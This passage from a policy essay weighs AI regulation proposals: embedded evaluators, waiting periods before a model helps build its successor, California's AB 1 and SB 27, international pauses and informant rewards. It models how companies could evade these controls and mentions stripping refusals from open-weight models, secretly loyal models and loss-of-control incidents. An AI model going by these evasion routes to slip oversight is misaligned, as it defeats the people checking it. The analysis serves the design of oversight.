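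Revenue limits have the opposite weakness, because a dangerous project may have no revenue. A company that relied on investors' money and kept its best model for itself could train an enormous model without facing California's fines. Wealthy start-ups already exist. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is supplying the start-up's computing power for at least the first year. A threshold based on total spending on AI development, including donated computing power, would cover such a company if it grew large enough and still exempt small ones.

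Amodei also says that pacing would slow development of the best models without holding back companies that are catching up. Anthropic would then lose some of its lead, so the proposal seems unlikely to be a simple plan to shut out competitors. But once the followers caught up, the same limit would apply to them, and they would struggle to overtake the leaders. The rule could therefore protect today's leading companies as a group.

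### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally secure the regulation that governs them and that it mainly benefits them. If a rule transfers $1 billion from 300 million people to five companies, each company gains an average of $200 million, while each person loses about $3. The companies will lobby hard for the rule, and the public will barely notice it. Stigler thought that industries with enough political power would use it to keep out newcomers. He noted that the American airline regulator hadn't let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

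Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

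Other critics want more regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

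Karpf is more persuasive about embedded evaluators than about motives. Bank examiners have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines, backing that evaluators invited in by an AI company lack. Karpf often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would work beside people with the same skills and be tempted to apply for a job there. Evaluators paid more by the company or its investors would have a different reason to be lenient. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

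In November, after Karpf's article appeared, Amodei called for legislation to make the safeguards compulsory. That would give evaluators legal backing but would not solve the problem of pay. Amodei also supports a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire experts quickly but would be especially easy to capture if no public agency supervised it.

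The evidence about companies' motives is mixed. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. That is a real setback for a company in a race. OpenAI warned California in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, it asked the state for stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, as saying that such rules could both be a "moat" against competitors and be necessary for safety.

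Kimura is right that these are compatible. A company can ask for a good rule for selfish reasons, or for a bad one with good intentions. Legislators can judge who would pay for a rule and who would enforce it more easily than they can judge the motives of the company that proposed it.

Companies can also capture policy by preventing regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing California's 2024 safety bill on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which is on the other side of this dispute, but the spending it describes is still a reason to suspect that industry influences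 weak rules too.

### The companies outside the room

Smaller developers have a more specific complaint about the American testing framework. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Those outside don't know the thresholds or who is on the list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models.

The framework apparently covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Open-weight developers, who publish their weights, don't have to undergo the review and might not be allowed to. Some of them fear that they could lose business because customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, much as websites preferred Google after the GDPR.

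Publishing the criteria and letting any developer request a test would remove much of this disadvantage. Officials may have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding who qualifies.

### Are open-weight models an alternative?

Some opponents of regulation would rather prevent concentration of power by spreading AI widely. Anyone with enough chips can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The original developer can't raise the price, change the terms or take the model back.

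This already makes some businesses less dependent on the leading AI companies. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) explains how the information company Thomson Reuters trains a strong open-weight model further on its own data. Cisco and Reddit are exploring similar approaches. The software company C3 AI found that a model with access to its documents still couldn't master C3's programming system, passing only 11% of the company's coding tests. Frontier models with extra tools passed about 60% but took around two minutes to respond.

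Most of these businesses still depend on someone else to build the original model. Zhang (2026) writes in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer* that it has become easy to use an AI model but "almost impossible to make one". If the original developers stopped publishing, the businesses would keep their old models and gradually fall behind.

Running models also takes chips, which supports Amodei's argument that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most compute. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. If everyone had the same model, those five could still run more than twice as many copies as everyone else combined. They rent much of their compute to others, but they could stop. Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but the ownership figures support it.

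Publishing weights is also voluntary. A company close to a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to keep its best model private, so open models can't replace a rule against exclusive access. Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, which would address exclusive access directly and let the seller keep its safeguards.

The main drawback of openness is the loss of those safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that users can customise downloaded models so that few guardrails remain. Someone planning a coup could remove a model's refusals and run it on private computers, where no supplier would notice. A government could do the same after a company like Anthropic had refused to help it. A state that broke a treaty could start from a published model and skip much of the work.

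Open-weight models therefore help reduce ordinary commercial dependence, and they give critics and small countries tools that nobody can withdraw. They do much less to stop a company or government that has far more chips than anyone else. Regulators could reasonably leave most of these models alone and test only those close to the frontier, before publication, while the developer can still decide not to release them. Amodei also supports such tests.

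### The danger of a strong regulator

An agency that can halt training runs can also decide which company leads. Suppose one company is a month ahead of its rival. If the agency stops only the leader for two months, the rival ends up a month ahead. An official could do this as a favour or in return for a promise of loyalty. An agency that could also restrict research and track every large group of chips would have more ways to help the companies it prefers.

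The American framework is voluntary, but it shows how such powers might build up. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a process that may be classified. Nolan reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the review, and that the company's employees would have limited access. This could prevent a company from misusing a dangerous model before the review ends, but for up to a month, officials might have better access to the country's most capable AI than the people who built it.

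Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a US representative who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI because the public can see and question what such an agency does.

Sacks thinks that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI developers, so that people could sue a company whose product harms them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This would avoid creating a powerful regulator, because the courts already exist and no official would have to license anything. But liability only works after someone has been harmed, and like a fine, it doesn't deter a company that expects to be beyond the courts' reach.

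Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the choice between weak and strong enforcement. Suppose that with weak enforcement there is a 30% chance that someone gains unchecked power by cheating. A strong regulator cuts this to 5%, but there is a chance, a, that the regulator or whoever controls it abuses its powers to the same end. If these risks are independent, the strong regulator is the safer choice when

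0.05 + 0.95a < 0.30

which means that a must be below about 26%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they will differ between countries. A regulator that answers to an elected legislature and independent courts is a better bet than one that answers only to a president.

### Designs that reduce both dangers

Two separate inspection teams would make both cheating and abuse harder. If the teams work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a breach, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) that at least one will find it. If the company has a 20% chance of capturing each team, it has a 4% chance of capturing both. The teams would need different employers and sources of money, because otherwise the same pressure could corrupt both.

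A regulator also needs to act quickly without being able to stop a company indefinitely. Inspectors could be allowed to halt a suspicious training run for two weeks, with only a court able to extend the halt. This would limit the harm from a mistaken halt and could still preserve most of the time available to respond when the suspicion was correct. The court would have to decide within those two weeks, so it would need judges and technical advisers ready to start at once.

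A regulator that can stop a model should not also be able to use it for its own purposes. Evaluators need to run a model to test it, but they don't need to copy its weights or put it to work for the government. Misuse would be easier to spot if the tests stayed on the developer's premises and both sides could check a record of them. Some forms of verification, such as the limits on connections between chips described earlier, reveal even less about the model.

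Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies without exempting dangerous ones by dividing the cost of evaluations according to compute. If ten developers each need a $20 million evaluation, the regulator could carry out all ten and recover the $200 million through a proportional levy. A developer with 1% of the group's compute would then pay $2 million instead of $20 million. The levy could also fund salaries high enough to keep good evaluators, and banning them for a few years from joining companies they had inspected would make them harder to influence with job offers.

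The government's own AI projects need inspectors too. If the agency that polices AI companies answers to a president who also runs a secret military AI project, strict enforcement could remove that president's only rivals. Inspectors who report to the legislature and have security clearance to enter military data centres would make it harder for a president to concentrate power this way.

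## Which rules would make compliance the better choice?

A rule can make compliance the better choice by reducing what a cheat could gain, revealing a breach early or leaving someone able to respond. In the earlier formula, these effects lower G, raise p and keep q low. One of them alone is often not enough. Inspectors soon noticed North Korea's breach, but other countries couldn't safely punish it. California can take AI companies to court, but its frontier AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

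### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators mainly help to reveal breaches early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company accept a team of these evaluators. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether models behave as intended. It would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

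A tester who sees a model only before its release has to rely on what the company hands over. An evaluator who works inside the company could notice an unannounced model, read the records of a training run and ask engineers about anything odd. Inside evaluators are one of the few safeguards that might expose secret loyalty or exclusive access, because both leave traces inside a company and almost none outside it.

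The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Koonin sees merit in this model because examiners stay in constant contact with the bank, learn things in confidence and can require changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. The power to require changes is essential. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses.

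Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for its rivals. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, examine its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Regulators need figures like this to judge what a lead is worth. But because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could end it, and METR can't order Anthropic to stop anything.

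### A wait before each model builds the next

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Three of them (risk assessments, audits and evaluators) would let others find out about a danger. Pacing the frontier would slow development generally, and the speed limit on recursive self-improvement would slow the feedback loop that makes a small lead so valuable.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details of a proposed waiting period. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies have used AI for years for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to distinguish such tasks from a model building its successor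 without human intervention or understanding.

A company that secretly ignored the wait would gain a lead over rivals that observed it. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster than the old one did. In 90 days, the cheat would do 135 days' worth of research and end up 45 days ahead:

| Length of the wait | Lead gained if the new model speeds up research by 50% | Lead gained if it doubles the speed |
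|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |

A longer wait gives others more time to examine a model and catch up, but it also makes cheating more profitable. In the earlier example, a month's lead was worth €500 million, so 45 days would be worth about €750 million. Even a fine of €900 million would deter the company only if the chance of conviction were above 83%. The company could also cheat again with each new model. After six models, it would be nine months ahead, not counting the extra speed each lead would bring.

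Outsiders would have little chance of noticing a violation. The company would use the same chips in the same buildings, and rivals would see only that its next model arrived early. Researchers inside would know, and evaluators could check which models the research jobs were using. If evaluators inspected a random 5% of jobs and 100 jobs broke the rule, they would have a 99% chance of inspecting at least one of those 100 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only ten jobs broke the rule, the chance would be 40%. The company would be less likely to be caught if it used the new model less, but it would also gain less. This assumes that the company can't falsify the records.

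Companies could also dispute what the rule covers. Someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid that threshold by making many small improvements instead of a large one. It could also describe capability research as safety research, have the new model produce training data for an older one the developer may still use, or use an unfinished version before the wait begins. A good rule would cover unfinished versions and let evaluators, not the company, decide when the wait starts.

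Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Amodei says that even this wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström calls the promise "lame" and calculates that it would add just 84 days of delay over six generations of models. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

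If new models speed up research by 50%, a company that waits 90 days falls 45 days behind a rival that doesn't wait, while a 14-day wait puts it only a week behind. A law would impose the same wait on every company it covered, so a company could wait 90 days without losing ground to domestic competitors.

Anthropic has accepted some larger setbacks, including a six-week delay to its next model. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model instead of building its own.

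Foreign competition is a harder problem. Gan finds that if only the leading country makes its researchers use older models, that country reduces the danger from its own AI but increases the danger to the world, for the same reason as the risk ceiling described earlier. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Mowshowitz (2026) finds this reply convincing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The reply depends on the chip controls continuing to work and the precautions staying modest.

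A company would also still have exclusive access to its new model during the 90-day wait. It could use the model for anything except AI research, including influencing politicians or planning how to gain power.

### California's two bills

California lawmakers introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session. Two of them would turn much of Amodei's outline into law.

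AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describe the main changes:

| | SB 53 now | Under AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
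| Loss of control over a model | Developers report it only if it causes death or injury | Developers also report incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Training compute that makes a model "frontier" | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the strictest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research |
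| Outside examiners | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | The state can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

AB 1 does well on detection and response. Developers would have to assess models before using them internally as well as before releasing them. The state would assign the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones. Because the threshold is based on spending, it would cover a rich start-up with no revenue.

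The bill does less to address concentration of power itself. It treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, but the official summary doesn't mention secret loyalty or exclusive access. An evaluator who found that a chief executive was keeping a model for private use might have nothing to report under the law. California also can't send evaluators into a federal military project.

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow development directly. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute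 between safety and capability work, and independent evaluators would check those reports. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, says it would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, which he didn't name.

A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capability research doesn't limit the amount, because companies keep adding chips. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company's total compute doubles every six months. To hold the compute used for capability research constant, the state would have to cut the cap to about 14% after one quarter and 5% after a year. A proportional cap also leaves the company with the most chips in the lead. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27 could allow absolute limits on how far capabilities advance, which would avoid both problems but would be much harder to measure.

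The monthly reports would reveal some breaches within weeks, as long as evaluators could tell safety research from capability research. The two overlap, and a company near its cap would have a strong incentive to classify ambiguous projects as safety research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the state would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing limits. These requirements would protect companies from arbitrary decisions but slow the state's response.

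Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he says the risk of poor implementation would have put him off SB 27 a year earlier. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also welcomed the bills, though one at OpenAI had doubts about capping shares of compute. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" by adopting basic safety practices on their own. If he is right, many people in the industry would prefer a rule that bound everyone, and some would help enforce it.

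Neither bill is law yet, and both may change. Koonin notes that a federal order from December 2025 is meant to override state AI laws. Amodei instead wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further.

Other senators have proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. A moratorium would avoid arguments about the right cap, but it would increase the reward for cheating, because a company that ignored it would be the only one speeding up.

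### A cap on risk, and a pause between states

The AI Futures Project proposes to limit danger rather than compute. Under its domestic plan, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's AI development, and the government would cap that risk. In the project's worked example, which Gan uses, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are judgements rather than measurements.

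Unlike a fixed wait, this plan makes safety research a way to compete, because a company that has reached the cap can move faster only by making its AI safer. But the company would also gain by persuading assessors that its risks were low. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling has the same weakness as a fixed wait when one country adopts it alone. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety, as SB 27 might, would fit that model better because it spreads the delay more evenly.

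Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute and open its research to the other. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited ones.

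Plan A's inspections would make a breach at a declared site fairly easy to notice, but the pause is long. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts only until month 18.9, well short of the 60 months in a five-year pause. If compute continued to double every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over those five years. The two countries would almost certainly have to limit chips as well as training.

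The 2029 agreement could also come too late to prevent concentration of power. If Mowshowitz is right about recursive self-improvement, a company or state could have a decisive advantage before then. And AI as capable as top human experts might already be able to replace the officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. A pause at that level would limit each country's power over the other but not a leader's power at home, so both countries would need domestic limits too.

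### Rewards and personal penalties

Whistleblower protection reduces what an informant loses by reporting, and a reward can leave the informant better off. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in future pay by reporting a breach. Under California's current $1 million limit on fines, a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which wouldn't cover the loss. If the fine were €900 million, even a 10% share would be €90 million.

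A reward that depends on a fine disappears if the company becomes too powerful to be forced to pay. Paying informants a fixed sum from public funds as soon as a regulator confirms the breach would avoid this and would discourage them from waiting for the fine to grow. Such a reward could matter even in a small project. If 50 people each had a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that at least one would report is 40%. In Grimes's model, the chance for a group that size was about 1% at most. Rewards would be of little use to someone on a secret state project who had no safe country to go to.

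Personal penalties change the incentives of the people a company needs to break the rules. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that one of December's California bills would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. This could make companies more careful, but escapes are often accidents, and severe punishment for accidents gives people a reason to hide them. Criminal penalties are better suited to lying to an evaluator or concealing a training run. If a named executive had to sign each monthly compute report, prosecutors would know whom to charge when a report was false.

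Regulators could also stop executives from selling their shares before investigators have had time to find a breach. Suppose the executive in the earlier example, who gained €5 million from the breach, must hold €20 million of shares for five years and loses them all if the breach is discovered. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss is €6 million, which is more than the gain.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Otherwise, a company could use its compliance with a weak law as a defence. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

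### Making compliance worth more

Governments can threaten a company with much bigger losses if they act together. In the worked example, the EU makes up a quarter of the company's market, and the threat of a year's exclusion from it would deter the company only if its chance of escaping punishment was below about 33%. If countries that provided three-quarters of its turnover all threatened to exclude it, the threat would work as long as that chance was below about 78%. But each government would be tempted to let the company stay, especially if its hospitals and banks relied on the company's models.

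Rewarding states for compliance may be more realistic than punishing them for cheating. Suppose members of the agreement in Aarne and Petrie's model shared enough medical and economic benefits to raise the value of complying from 1 to 1.5. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state that valued winning at 2 would then need an 83% chance of winning, up from 56%, for cheating to be the better choice. For a state that valued winning at 5, the threshold would rise only from 22% to 33%. So shared benefits can satisfy a state that mainly wants prosperity, but not a ruler who wants domination.

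The benefits of complying should be ones that others can withdraw. A country that received a model's weights could keep them after breaking the agreement and might use them to catch up faster. Access to a model that runs in another country's data centre, or to the medicines it helps discover, would reward compliance without helping a country catch up if it later broke the agreement.

Matched safety research, in which both countries do verified safety work during a pause, makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. In Gan's example, it extends the agreement to month 25.5, but halving the cost of monitoring adds almost twice as much time, so governments with a limited budget should probably not neglect cheaper inspection. Safety research could also make an ambitious ruler more willing to race, because it makes AI easier to control.

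### Koonin's alternative

Koonin would give up on general restraint and shape AI development in limited ways. American developers would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety test results and what went wrong. A government body could read these records in confidence. Koonin prefers this record-keeping to requiring approval before release, but warns that badly designed paperwork could become "compliance theater".

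The rest of the agenda assumes that dangerous AI will exist anyway. The government would protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, learn to detect and counter hostile AI systems, and secure model weights and supply chains. It would try to keep the United States at the frontier, because Koonin thinks regulation that slows only the West is "strategic abdication". It would also fund interpretability research to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave.

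Koonin wants narrow international bans on AI uses with severe dangers and few benefits. The candidates are lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Koonin's model is the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which suppliers can check against a list of dangerous sequences. States should be less tempted to break such a ban than a general pause, since they could comply and still use AI for almost everything else. But autonomous weapons may not fit this description, because armies see large benefits in them, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether software or a person had chosen a target.

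Koonin and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to slow AI development. Both want examiners in close contact with AI companies, and both want the United States to stay ahead. Koonin would also let examiners require changes. If examiners can require a company to fix a dangerous model, they can already cause delays.

Resilience, which Koonin describes as protection against misuse, works less well against concentrated power. Secure infrastructure would make it harder for a company or foreign state to seize control by hacking, and secure weights would make it harder to steal a lead. But neither helps against people who already have lawful control, such as a president who commands the army or a company whose loyal model every ministry has chosen to use. Nor do they stop a company from gaining power by outgrowing the economy, since that requires no attack.

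Some of the agenda could increase the gains from breaking the rules. If the United States stays far ahead in AI, whoever controls the leading American company or the federal government gains more by escaping domestic checks. Tools for countering hostile AI could also help an executive branch monitor its opponents.

Broader resilience would address power more directly. Governments could avoid relying on a single AI supplier and keep enough trained people to run essential services without AI. Courts, legislatures and journalists could have capable AI systems that the executive doesn't control. These measures would reduce what a usurper could gain and preserve people who could respond. Interpretability research might help most against secret loyalties, if it let inspectors find them before anyone relied on the model.

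### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Does it reduce the gain from cheating? | Does it reveal a breach early? | Does it leave someone able to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | Yes, inside companies | Only if a regulator can act on what they find |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | No, a longer wait increases it | Only with evaluators | Yes, if most companies obey it |
| AB 1 | Slightly | Yes, through evaluators and fast reporting | Yes, through emergency orders |
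| SB 27 | No, tighter limits increase it | Often within weeks | Yes, though formal findings may take time |
| A cap on each company's risk | Partly, because safety work allows faster progress | Depends on the assessors | Yes, the government |
| Plan A | No, a cheat could overtake a paused rival | Yes at declared sites, less so at hidden ones | Yes, but for less time as compute grows |
| Rewards for informants | No | Yes, if people feel safe enough to report | No |
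| Personal liability | Yes, for executives and their helpers | No, and it may discourage reports of accidents | Yes, while courts can still act |
| Joint exclusion from markets | Yes, if governments act together | No | Yes, while the company needs customers |
| Shared benefits for states | Yes, unless the ruler mainly wants power | No | Partly, if others can withdraw them |
| Matched safety research | Somewhat | No | It helps an agreement last longer |
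| Koonin's records and examiners | No | Yes, in American companies | Yes, against those companies |
| Koonin's resilience measures | Yes for hacking and theft, not for abuse of lawful control | Partly | Yes, against outside attackers |
| Koonin's narrow bans | No, but there is less to gain than from breaking a general pause | Depends on the use | Other states |
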